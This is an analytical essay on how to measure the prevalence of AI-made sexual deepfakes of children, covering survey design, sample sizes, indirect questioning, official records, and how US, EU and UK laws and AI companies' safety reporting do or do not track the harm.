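Estimates are hard to compare when studies ask different questions, as research on adults shows. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* cites estimates of the non-consensual sharing of intimate images that range from 1.1% to 28.5%. Different samples account for some of the spread, but the wording of the questions also varied. Some researchers asked about "posting" an image and others about "sending" or "distributing" it, and "nude", "sexual" and "intimate" don't cover the same pictures.

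Official bodies have agreed on names and categories. According to UNICEF's *When Numbers Demand Action* (2024), the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the classification of violence against children in March 2023. UNICEF's *Data brief on Measuring Technology-facilitated Violence against Children* (2025) applies it to abuse that involves technology. More than 40 organisations worked with ECPAT International on the second edition of its Terminology Guidelines, published in April 2025. Childlight's *Into the Light 2025 Index* takes definitions from both the classification and the Guidelines. A classification helps statisticians categorise an act, but a survey also needs questions that a 14-year-old will understand, and there seems to be no agreed wording for asking about deepfake nudes.

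A survey could adapt the definition in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a study of victims and perpetrators. The definition separates four acts, all done without the person's knowledge or approval: creating an image, sharing it, threatening to create one and threatening to share one. The table lists possible survey questions based on these acts.

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| In the past 12 months, has anyone made a fake or altered nude or sexual picture or video of you without your permission? | Counts victims even if nobody shared the image |
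| Has anyone shared one with anybody else? | Separates private images from those that went round a school |
| Has anyone threatened to make or share one? | Catches blackmail, including threats with no image behind them |
| Has any of this ever happened to you, and how old were you the first time? | Gives a lifetime figure and excludes abuse after 18 |
| How do you know? (I saw it; someone who saw it told me; I heard a rumour) | Separates firm cases from rumours |
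| Who made it, and had you agreed? | Removes self-made images and shared jokes |
| Did they use AI? (I know they did; I think so; no; I don't know) | Separates known from suspected AI |

The question about AI comes last because some victims, like the young woman in Montenegro, can't tell how someone made a picture.

Consent is harder to ask about. ONS tested a questionnaire that first asked young people about their sexual experiences, then whether they had wanted them. Many interviewees didn't realise they should include both wanted and unwanted experiences, and one worried that grouping them might feel invalidating to people who had suffered abuse. Putting "without your permission" in the first question avoids these problems, and the later question about who made the image lets respondents correct a misreading.

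The past-year question matters most for tracking trends, because a lifetime figure changes slowly even when the rate of abuse changes quickly. But people tend to count older events as recent, so interviewers get more accurate answers when they ask about events since a date that respondents can picture, such as the start of the last school year.

### Where to find the children

ONS first planned to take tablets into classrooms, where pupils aged 11 to 16 would answer anonymously. In May 2026 it announced that it had paused this plan. Very few schools had agreed to a pilot, and each needed a lot of help, including separate information sessions for staff, parents and pupils. Some wanted to survey several classes at once, which would take many more tablets or school devices. Ethics committees doubted that schools could keep every screen on their own devices private, and worried that pupils might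 use the ONS tablets to take photos. Selecting schools at random loses much of its value if only schools comfortable with the subject take part.

Classroom surveys can still work. The Finnish study described earlier reached more than 70,000 pupils, though mostly with less sensitive questions. But Britain's experience suggests that a government can't assume schools will cooperate.

ONS has turned to an online survey of people aged 16 to 25, sampled from the health service's patient register. Those aged 16 and 17 will answer about the past year and their whole lives, and older respondents about the time before they turned 18. ONS has funding for 2026 to 2027 and expects to publish results in the first half of 2027. The survey will exclude children who are now under 16, but Thorn found that 13- and 14-year-olds were at least as likely to be victims as older teenagers.

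Another British survey already reaches younger children. The redesigned Children's Crime Survey for England and Wales uses linked education and health records to select children aged 10 to 15, who answer online. Its latest results are based on 6,031 children. According to ONS (2026), 12% of those aged 13 to 15 had received a sexual message in the past 12 months, and about half of these, roughly 6% of the age group, had received photos. Steel found that 54% of American teenagers had received a nudified image at some point. The countries, ages and periods differ, but a gap this large is another reason to get a better sample before relying on the 54%.

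The children's survey doesn't yet ask about victimisation, but ONS plans to add questions on that and on bullying. The first few questions in the table would fit well there. ONS also had to restart its time series when it replaced interviewers with an online form, because the answers aren't comparable. A new programme should therefore settle its method before the first wave, or run the old and new methods side by side for a year when it changes method.

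A US household survey could include the same questions. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supporting Statement for School Crime Supplement to the National Crime Victimization Survey* describes interviews with people aged 12 to 18, which the Census Bureau has carried out 14 times since 1989. The 2025 questionnaire, which accompanies the *Supporting Statement*, asks about bullying by other students. The item closest to a question about deepfake nudes asks whether someone "Purposely shared your private information, photos, or videos in a hurtful way". A student could answer yes because of a fake nude or a leaked text message. Interviewers ask these questions in person or by telephone, so a parent may hear the answer, and students would need to answer a question about deepfake nudes privately on a screen.

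### How many respondents

Suppose a survey needs to tell a rate of 4% from a rate of 6%, the two figures that Thorn found a year apart. Two conventions set the sample size. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a change when none has happened, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a change that is real. That second probability is the survey's *power*. For a simple random sample, the number of respondents in each wave is:

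n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.06, n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860. Even if Thorn's samples of 724 and 657 teenagers had been random, they would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 4%.

A survey of whole classes needs more pupils than a simple random sample, because classmates' answers resemble one another. With classes of 25 and an *intraclass correlation* (the ρ in the design-effect formula for household surveys) of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2. This raises the required sample from 1,860 to about 4,100 pupils, or 164 classes.

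| Change to detect | Pupils per wave, chosen individually | Pupils per wave, in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 | 4,100 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 8,400 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,740 | 17,000 |

The lower rows are probably closer to what a real programme would need, because UNICEF's past-year rates were mostly below 3% and a rise from 1% to 1.5% would be serious. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. It could be much higher if cases are concentrated in a few classes, and at 0.2 even the first row would need about 10,800 pupils. A pilot should measure the correlation before anyone sets a budget.

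ONS put the minimum for its own survey at 45,000 respondents, but that survey would cover ten kinds of violence or abuse, some of them presumably rare in smaller groups of children. ONS invited about 800 people to a field test in January 2026, and 31.4% responded. At that rate, 1,860 completed questionnaires would take about 5,900 invitations, and the people who didn't reply might differ from those who did. A larger sample wouldn't correct for that difference, so some of the money should go on visits or calls to a random group of the people who didn't reply.

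### Testing the questions and catching false answers

Researchers can find bad wording cheaply through cognitive interviews, in which volunteers answer draft questions and explain how they understood them. ONS held 20 in two rounds, and the second round showed that some of its changes had created new problems. A question about criminal exploitation had at first picked up ordinary peer pressure, so ONS changed "anyone" to "adults". But the question now followed several about home life, and many people thought "adults" meant their parents, so ONS had to rewrite the introduction. Twenty interviews with teenagers might have shown whether Steel's respondents were confusing images made with permission and images made without it.

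Tests can't stop respondents from lying or joking. A teenager who reads every question and says yes for fun would pass all of Steel's quality checks. A decoy question, like Pew's about submarine licences, can catch some of these respondents. It should have the same form as the real question, for example by asking whether anyone has registered a boat in the respondent's name without permission.

If 3% of 4,100 pupils (123) report a deepfake nude and 1% (41) say yes to the test question about the boat, then about 1% of pupils are giving false answers to this type of question, and up to a third of the 123 reports could be false. Analysts can recount without the pupils who said yes to both, or use the 1% as the false-positive rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula. A programme should publish the figure before and after the correction.

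Decoy questions have two weaknesses. An absurd one may draw more joke answers than the real question does, which would make the correction too large. A girl who wrongly believes a rumour about a fake nude will correctly say no to the decoy about the boat, so the decoy won't detect her mistake. Asking "How do you know?" would help with rumours, and asking a few hundred respondents again two weeks later would show how many of those who said it had ever happened changed their answers.

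### Indirect questions

Some victims won't disclose abuse even when they answer privately on a screen. Survey researchers can use indirect methods that hide each person's answer to the sensitive question. In a *list experiment*, half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Someone has made a fake nude of me." If the first group averages 2.00 true statements and the second averages 2.04, the difference implies that the fifth statement is true of 4% of people.

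The privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, the totals vary widely between people for reasons unrelated to abuse. With 4,100 individually chosen respondents, the margin of error on the 4% would be about six percentage points either way, compared with 0.6 points for a direct question. Telling 4% from 6% would take about 157,000 respondents a wave, compared with 1,860 for a direct question. Well-chosen statements could perhaps halve the larger number.

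*Randomised response* is cheaper but more unusual. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 52% say yes, the estimated rate is (0.52 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 4%. At that rate, the method would need about 26 times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise, and all of them would have to follow the instructions.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that reluctance to answer honestly usually shifted the results by less than ten percentage points. When the true rate is low, the error from concealment is also small in percentage points, because concealment can't lower a figure by more than the rate itself. If the true rate is 6% and a third of victims hide it, a direct question gives 4%. That two-point error is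 smaller than the typical chance error of a list experiment with 4,100 people, which is about three points. In this example, a list experiment would be more accurate only with more than about 10,000 respondents.

Even then, a list experiment might fail. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to AI models, explains that it assumes the extra statement doesn't change people's answers about the others and that people report their totals honestly. Kotsadam and Løvgren (2025), in *Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments*, tested the method by asking more than 24,000 Norwegians about domestic violence. Adding the sensitive statement lowered the average total, which can't happen if everyone answers honestly. In *Using a list experiment to measure intimate partner violence* (2024), a study in rural Ethiopia, some estimated rates were negative. Both studies suggest that some respondents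 choose a low total to avoid any association with abuse.

List experiments have a mixed record. *Method Matters* used them in Nigeria and Rwanda and found that women systematically under-reported partner violence when interviewers asked directly. But *What Works for Measuring Intimate Partner Violence* reports that list experiments in Russia lowered disclosure for the broad definitions of violence that the UN suggests. These studies concern partner violence, and nobody seems to have used the method to ask teenagers about deepfake nudes.

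Letting respondents answer on a private screen looks like a better use of the money. In Blair and colleagues' account, people distort their answers only if they think that someone who matters to them could learn what they said, prefers a particular answer and could punish them for giving a different one. A teenager who knows that no parent, teacher or classmate will see the answers has much less reason to lie.

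### Asking children safely

Parental consent protects children but can distort the sample. Steel lost nearly nine in ten families at the consent stage. In 2024 ONS recommended letting children aged 13 or over decide for themselves, partly because an abusive parent could otherwise keep a child out of the survey. Researchers in Norway already accept children's own consent from age 12. Schools and ethics committees objected to the ONS recommendation, so ONS switched to letting parents of children of any age opt out, and acknowledged that this could lower the response. An opt-out should still lose fewer families than Steel's method, because children stay in the survey if their parents do nothing.

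Researchers also have to decide what to do when a child discloses abuse. ONS at first intended to refer children to the authorities if their answers raised a serious concern. But most of the young people with experience of abuse and most of the professionals it consulted preferred full anonymity. They expected that children would lie or refuse to take part if an answer could trigger a referral, and that some would feel they had lost control again. ONS dropped the referrals. Instead, in its school design, a worrying answer would bring up a message thanking the child and giving details of a helpline and an online chat, open day and night until 60 days after the survey ended. Schools understood the reasons but disliked not knowing which pupils were in danger.

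Steel's survey was also anonymous. Parents and children used separate links, so nobody could connect a child's answers to a family. Both groups received contact details for counsellors and the police.

ONS cites research on harm from survey questions which found that "participant distress is infrequent and transitory". In the cognitive interviews, though, several people found it burdensome to say whether they had felt pressured, because they now saw the event differently than they had at the time. ONS changed the question to ask how they feel about it now. Most schools expected more pupils to seek help after a survey, and one already had a waiting list for support. A survey about deepfake nudes also risks teaching children that the tools exist, so it should not name any tools or describe how they work.

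A 15-year-old who admits making a fake nude of a classmate may be confessing to a serious crime. Steel kept no internet addresses, asked for few personal details and left out free-text boxes, where a child might have named someone. Without free text, though, analysts can't check a claimed case against a description. In Ofcom's school pilot, pupils could answer any question with "I don't want to answer this", which is better than forcing a reluctant child to confess or lie. Legal protection also helps. Interviewers for the American school crime survey tell students that the law forbids sharing their answers with their school or family.

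### Linking surveys to records

Survey results are more useful when researchers can compare them with official counts for the same place and year. Suppose a region has 200,000 teenagers, and a survey finds that 2% (4,000) were victims of AI-enabled sexual abuse in the past year and that 10% of those told the police. The police should then have about 400 such cases. If they have marked only 100 as involving AI, officers may be failing to label some cases, some respondents may be wrong, or both. The comparison doesn't require matching names, so the survey can stay anonymous.

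This comparison needs a large survey. A sample of 4,100 would include about 82 victims, eight of whom (10%) had told the police, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 18%. With 45,000 respondents, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%.

It also needs a fixed unit. Safe Online reports that in the first phase of Disrupting Harm, about 3% of victims contacted the police and 3% called a helpline. UNICEF's later figure, from the same project, is that children reported fewer than 1% of cases to any official body. Safe Online's figures count victims, while UNICEF's counts instances of abuse and covers more countries and more kinds of abuse. An analyst who used the wrong figure to estimate total cases would be off by a factor of at least three.

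Police forms could copy Japan's distinction between confirmed and suspected AI use, and add the victim's age and whether the suspect goes to the same school. American forces couldn't currently supply the school information because, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics points out, police statistics aren't organised in a way that identifies crimes at school. English schools may become a better source because, according to Schools Week, they have had to treat AI-generated sexual images of children as safeguarding incidents since September 2026. A national count would still need a common form and somebody to collect it.

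The tipline needs to replace its single "Generative AI" box with separate fields. The first should record whether AI made the file, a user asked for it, a user uploaded it to an AI tool, or a company found it in training data. Others should record whether a person has checked the file and whether it shows an identifiable child. Pfefferkorn notes that the form also has no field for whether a file matches a known image in a database. Companies can leave optional fields empty, so legislators would have to make the main ones compulsory.

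NCMEC could also question sudden jumps in reports. By Pfefferkorn's calculation, reports from Amazon's AI unit rose from 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day. If someone had checked a random sample of 1,000 files at that point, they would have found only about four that were CSAM.

Company figures need outside checks. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, argues that researchers can't reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts open their data. Researchers can test some things without a company's permission, such as how it responds to reports. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites an audit in which X removed none of the content reported as non-consensual sexual material within three weeks, but quickly removed content reported for copyright infringement. Measuring how much abuse a company's scanners miss requires checking a random sample of the uploads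 they cleared. Because possessing CSAM is a crime, a hotline or another body with legal authority would have to do the checking.

### Victims who never find out

Victim surveys can't count people who don't know that someone has made an image of them, and changing the questions or the sample won't fix this. The people who make these images do know, so researchers have to ask them as well.

People who make sexual deepfakes do answer survey questions about it. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which creators most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and 22% said they had wanted to destroy the person's reputation. People who had shared images more often reported sharing ones of men (56%) than of women (41%), which is surprising and may be a sign of false answers. Small studies can also miss the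 makers who matter most here, those who share nothing, because their victims are the most likely to stay unaware. All ten perpetrators in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had shared images as well as creating them.

A youth survey should ask makers how many different people under 18 they depicted in the past year, and how many of those people know. If 62 of 4,100 pupils admit making such images, with an average of two schoolmates each, that makes 124 depictions. If only 82 pupils say they were victims, about a third of the people depicted may not know. The true share could be smaller if several boys made fakes of the same girl, or larger if some of the 82 were victims of adults or if other makers denied it. Makers' answers about who knows would give a second estimate, but with only 62 makers its margin of error would be at least 12 points either way, so researchers would need to combine several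 years of data.

Surveys of pupils don't reach adults who make these images, but police may find those adults' victims when they search a suspect's devices. If officers recorded whether each identified victim had known about the images, they would have direct evidence of how many had not, though only for offenders who get caught. A stranger who makes an image on his own computer and shows it to nobody would be counted only if he admitted it in a survey or the police seized the computer.

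## Using the figures in law and in AI companies' risk assessments

A legislature can ban an act without knowing how common it is, but it needs evidence that people do it, that it hurts someone, and that existing law doesn't already cover it. One documented case, such as the one at an Iowa school where classmates made fake nudes of 44 girls, can establish the first two points.

Other decisions depend on a rate. Suppose a school lesson costs $5 per pupil and prevents a quarter of the cases that would otherwise happen that year. Each prevented case costs $1,000 if 2% of pupils become victims each year, $5,000 at 0.4% (UNICEF's rate for Montenegro), and $167 at 12% (roughly what Steel's survey would imply if the cases were spread over three years). A government willing to pay $5,000 per prevented case can buy the lesson without settling which survey is right. But if it has to divide one budget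 among deepfakes, grooming and bullying, it needs to know how their rates compare. Judging whether a law worked requires measuring the same rate at least once before the law and once after.

### The Take It Down Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The maximum sentence for publishing is three years if the person is a minor and two if not. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it.

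The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025) argues for the law by describing the harm to victims, including humiliation, depression, self-harm and blackmail, and how hard it is for them to get images taken down. It refers to a "growing crisis" but doesn't estimate how many people are affected. The committee approved the bill 49 to 1.

The advocacy group ARI (2025) used two figures, though neither was needed to justify the offence. It cited the Center for Democracy and Technology's school poll as evidence that adolescents are frequent targets, but that poll measured how many students and teachers had heard of a case. ARI's memo, dated April 2025, also repeats an old forecast that more deepfake videos would appear in 2023 than in all other years combined, still worded as "by the end of this year".

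The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, or any agency to measure how common the abuse is. House committees must state a bill's performance goals. This committee's were to define criminal penalties and to make platforms set up a removal process. Congress met both goals by passing the law, so meeting them doesn't show whether fewer children are victims.

Some data may emerge anyway. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for them (FTC (2026)). According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a law firm's alert, the agency's chairman also told platforms that they should give each request an identifying number. If platforms published the number of requests and the time each removal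 took, outsiders could see whether the 48-hour rule was working. The number of requests would still rise as more victims learned of the process, even if abuse did not become more common. Experts quoted by CyberScoop also question the agency's resources and priorities, so few enforcement cases would be weak evidence that platforms were complying.

Existing surveys are also poorly suited to detecting the law's effect. The offence covers publishing and threats, while Thorn and UNICEF asked whether someone had *made* a fake. If the law stopped every boy from posting such images but none from making them, the survey results would hardly change. The House committee's summary describes creating an image as an offence too, but the text of the Act doesn't. Prosecutions under the Act would be a poor guide as well, because it exempts images that already count as child pornography under federal law.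 Prosecutions over the most explicit fakes of minors would therefore be recorded under the older offences.

### The EU ban

The EU's ban on nudification systems, an amendment to its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers, among other things, selling a system made for nudification and selling one without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. A company that sells a general-purpose image generator can therefore break the law if the system's safeguards are poor. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect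 Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

As in Washington, the main argument was about a gap in the law and who was being hurt. Michael McNamara, one of the two lawmakers who steered the bill through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a "lacuna" in how the law dealt with deepfakes. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, he said that the apps harm "real people, overwhelmingly women". A separate Euronews (2026) article reported 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps worldwide, a 118% increase in 2024 and a tenfold rise in AI incidents by early 2026. Like the traffic figures for nudify sites, these numbers are evidence of a large market but little evidence of how many children are victims.

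In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) called the evidence clear and welcomed the ban, but wanted it worded so that it wouldn't cover legitimate uses. A better estimate of prevalence wouldn't help with the wording, which depends on what the banned systems do and who else uses them.

The ban does not require anyone to count victims. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has the Commission consider each year whether to change the list of banned practices, but the Commission can do that without a survey. A second rule that took full effect on the same day may help a little. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read, which could make it easier for hotlines to label files correctly, although an offender running a modified model at home has no reason to keep the mark.

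The EU also seems to lack a baseline. None of the countries in UNICEF's household surveys is an EU member, and the Spanish survey of young adults asked about the whole of childhood. Researchers could still get most of a baseline by surveying teenagers early in 2027 about the past 12 months, nearly all of which would be before the ban. If 2% had been victims in that period and the ban halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 randomly chosen teenagers per wave to detect the change, using the formula in the previous section. To separate the ban's effect from other causes, they would also need to ask the same questions in a similar country outside the EU.

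### Britain's power to test models

In Britain, testing a model for this kind of misuse could itself be a crime, because a developer whose test led an image generator to produce CSAM had made CSAM. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the speaker proposing a change in the law told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the government create a legal defence for testers it authorises, who could include AI developers and the IWF. That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers must make regulations to create the defence.

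That argument doesn't depend on statistics, but the government cited some when it announced the measure. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) states in its headline that reports had more than doubled, but its notes show that the number of images and videos had fallen. The table compares the press release's figures, which cover January to October, with the IWF's later figures for whole years.

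| What the IWF counted | January–October 2024 | January–October 2025 | Change | Change over the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated CSAM | 199 | 426 | +114% | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 | −14% | +14% |
| Images and videos in the most severe category | 2,621 | 3,086 | +18% | – |
| Images of children aged 0–2 | 5 | 92 | +1,740% | – |

The total was down 14% when ministers announced the law and up 14% seven weeks later, so the figures could have supported a claim of either a rise or a fall. If both totals count the same things, the IWF must have found almost 2,500 items in November and December, compared with about 580 in the same months of 2024. The definitions may differ slightly, though, since the ten-month figure for reports in 2024 (199) is higher than the whole-year figure (193), which covers only realistic material.

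The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet lists the 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos as a key statistic both for this offence and for a change to the law on written instructions for abusers. The same list includes a more relevant item, a web page the IWF found with links to adapted models depicting 128 named victims. The page shows that a trade in these models exists, which is what the case for the offence requires.

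The Act doesn't require anyone to measure the effect of the offence or the testing power. Parliament could have added such a duty, since another section gives the government 12 months to review and report on how websites check the age and consent of people in pornography. Ministers can attach conditions to a tester's authorisation, and could use them to require testers to publish how many attempts they made on each model and how many succeeded. These figures would measure safeguards rather than abuse, but nobody outside the companies can currently measure those safeguards for CSAM.

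### What AI companies assess

Large AI companies publish two kinds of safety document. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its most advanced models, and what it will do if it finds them. A system card gives the test results for a particular model.

The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in place in late 2025 concentrated on catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. None had a category for sexual abuse of minors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deepfake nudes are a diffuse harm, made up of many separate and mostly private cases, so even if a million children became victims in a year, no single event would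 cross a threshold of that kind.

The companies forbid this abuse and address it through usage rules, filters and reports to NCMEC. Their system cards cover it as one of several kinds of banned content. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives the share of test prompts on sexual content involving minors to which the model's response broke no rules. OpenAI's March 2025 document on GPT-4o's image generator also reports how often the generator wrongly refused harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 cards describe separate child-safety tests. All of these tests measure how a model responds to prompts that testers chose.

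Such a score can't be turned into a number of victims. If a model blocks 99.5% of forbidden requests, 50 get through when users make 10,000 attempts a month and 5,000 get through when they make a million. The score is the same in both cases. It also describes single attempts, while a determined user tries again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed about 9.5% of the time:

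1 − 0.995^20 = 0.095

Users learn from refusals, so real attempts aren't independent and the true figure could be much higher. It could also be far lower if testers write cleverer prompts than most teenagers do.

The number of reports filed is an even worse measure, because a company that scans more will report more. Amazon's reports about its training data made its AI look more likely to produce CSAM than any other company's, but Pfefferkorn points out that Amazon was trying to keep such material out of its models.

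### Which tool made the image

To estimate how much harm a company's model causes, a risk assessor would have to know which images it made. Victims seldom know which tool was used, and Japan's police couldn't identify it in 88 of their 114 cases in 2025, even though they could question people and examine files. Several companies may also have contributed to one image, for example by training the model, hosting it, building a nudify site on it or carrying the site's advertisements. If four companies each counted the image, their combined total would include it four times.

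The assessor would then have to ask what the user would have done if the tool had refused:

images prevented = images blocked × (1 − share that users make with another tool)

A company that blocks 10,000 images has prevented 1,000 if users make 90% of them elsewhere, and 7,000 if they make only 30% elsewhere. Nobody has measured what share of blocked deepfake nudes users make elsewhere, and it probably varies a great deal between offenders. A 14-year-old acting on a dare may give up after two refusals. The UK government's factsheet describes offenders who adapt off-the-shelf models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. Refusals by a commercial chatbot will hardly affect them.

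This leads company data to overstate the effect of safeguards. When a service tightens its filters, its own count of abusive images falls by the full 10,000, even if users make some of those images elsewhere. For example, the restrictions on Grok's public images sharply reduced images of undressed people on X, but Grok's separate app could still make more explicit ones. A youth survey would pick up only the net reduction, if that was large enough to detect. Surveys could also measure displacement directly by asking teenagers who admit making images which tool they used, whether another tool had blocked their request first, and what they did next. Because so few teenagers admit making images, researchers would have to pool several large survey waves.

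Displacement isn't a good excuse for weak safeguards, though, because a tool that is free, well known and built into a social network can create new demand, as the surge in Grok's images on X suggests.

### A precedent from OpenAI

A company can measure a diffuse harm among its own users if it chooses to. OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. The last column below applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed at the time.

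| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem with the help of clinicians, then estimated how often real conversations matched them. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results considerably. A false-positive rate of only 0.05% would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. OpenAI also used the definitions to test its models, and more than 170 mental-health specialists helped improve and grade the models' answers. The clinicians who graded the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

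Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, complained in the New York Times that the company had given no earlier figures, so readers couldn't tell whether things were getting better or worse. He wanted OpenAI to publish such figures regularly. Outsiders also couldn't check the estimates, because OpenAI held both the conversations and the method for classifying them. The figures can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people in crisis may talk to it as they would to a friend. The same problem of attribution arises with images.

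An AI company could do something similar for deepfake nudes by publishing, each quarter, the share of users who tried to make a sexual image of a real person or of someone who looked under 18, and the share of attempts that succeeded. Even done well, this would count the people making the images and not the victims, who, unlike ChatGPT users in crisis, may never have used the app. A company usually can't tell whether a photograph shows a classmate or a stranger, or whether she is 17 or 19. Its staff also can't keep and re-examine the images as freely as they could conversations. The figures would still improve on a count of reports because they would have a denominator.

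### Acting on weak numbers

UNICEF used its estimate of 1.2 million victims to call on every government to criminalise AI-generated CSAM and on developers to build in safeguards, saying that "children cannot wait for the law to catch up." Doubts about the estimate do little to weaken this demand. If sampling error and false answers had inflated it by half, the true figure would be 800,000 children in 11 countries, which would be just as strong a reason to make the act a crime. Waiting for a better estimate would also harm particular children, because the measurement programme needed to settle the matter takes years to set up. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners thought even the British testing law did too little.

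Pfefferkorn objects that a bad number can lead people to direct help to the wrong place. She argues that the inflated tipline figures were no basis for sound policy or for judging what resources NCMEC needs, and that a clearer reporting form might have changed the debate over how to regulate AI for child safety. A legislator who believed there was a very large amount of AI-generated CSAM might fund more analysts to sort files, when the greater need was for someone at school whom a 14-year-old could tell about what had happened.

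The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because UNICEF mostly argues for bans and safeguards, while Pfefferkorn mostly worries about priorities and budgets. They do conflict when a ban's supporters rely on a figure that is later discredited, which gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the whole problem. Supporters could avoid this by basing their case on the harm to victims and the lack of remedies, as the House committee did.

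The mix of cases may matter more for budgets than the total. The money should go to schools if most victims are girls whose classmates pass images around, but to police and platforms' messaging services if many are boys blackmailed by strangers. Surveys and press reports differ on this mix, and a more precise national rate wouldn't resolve the difference unless the survey also asked who made the image.
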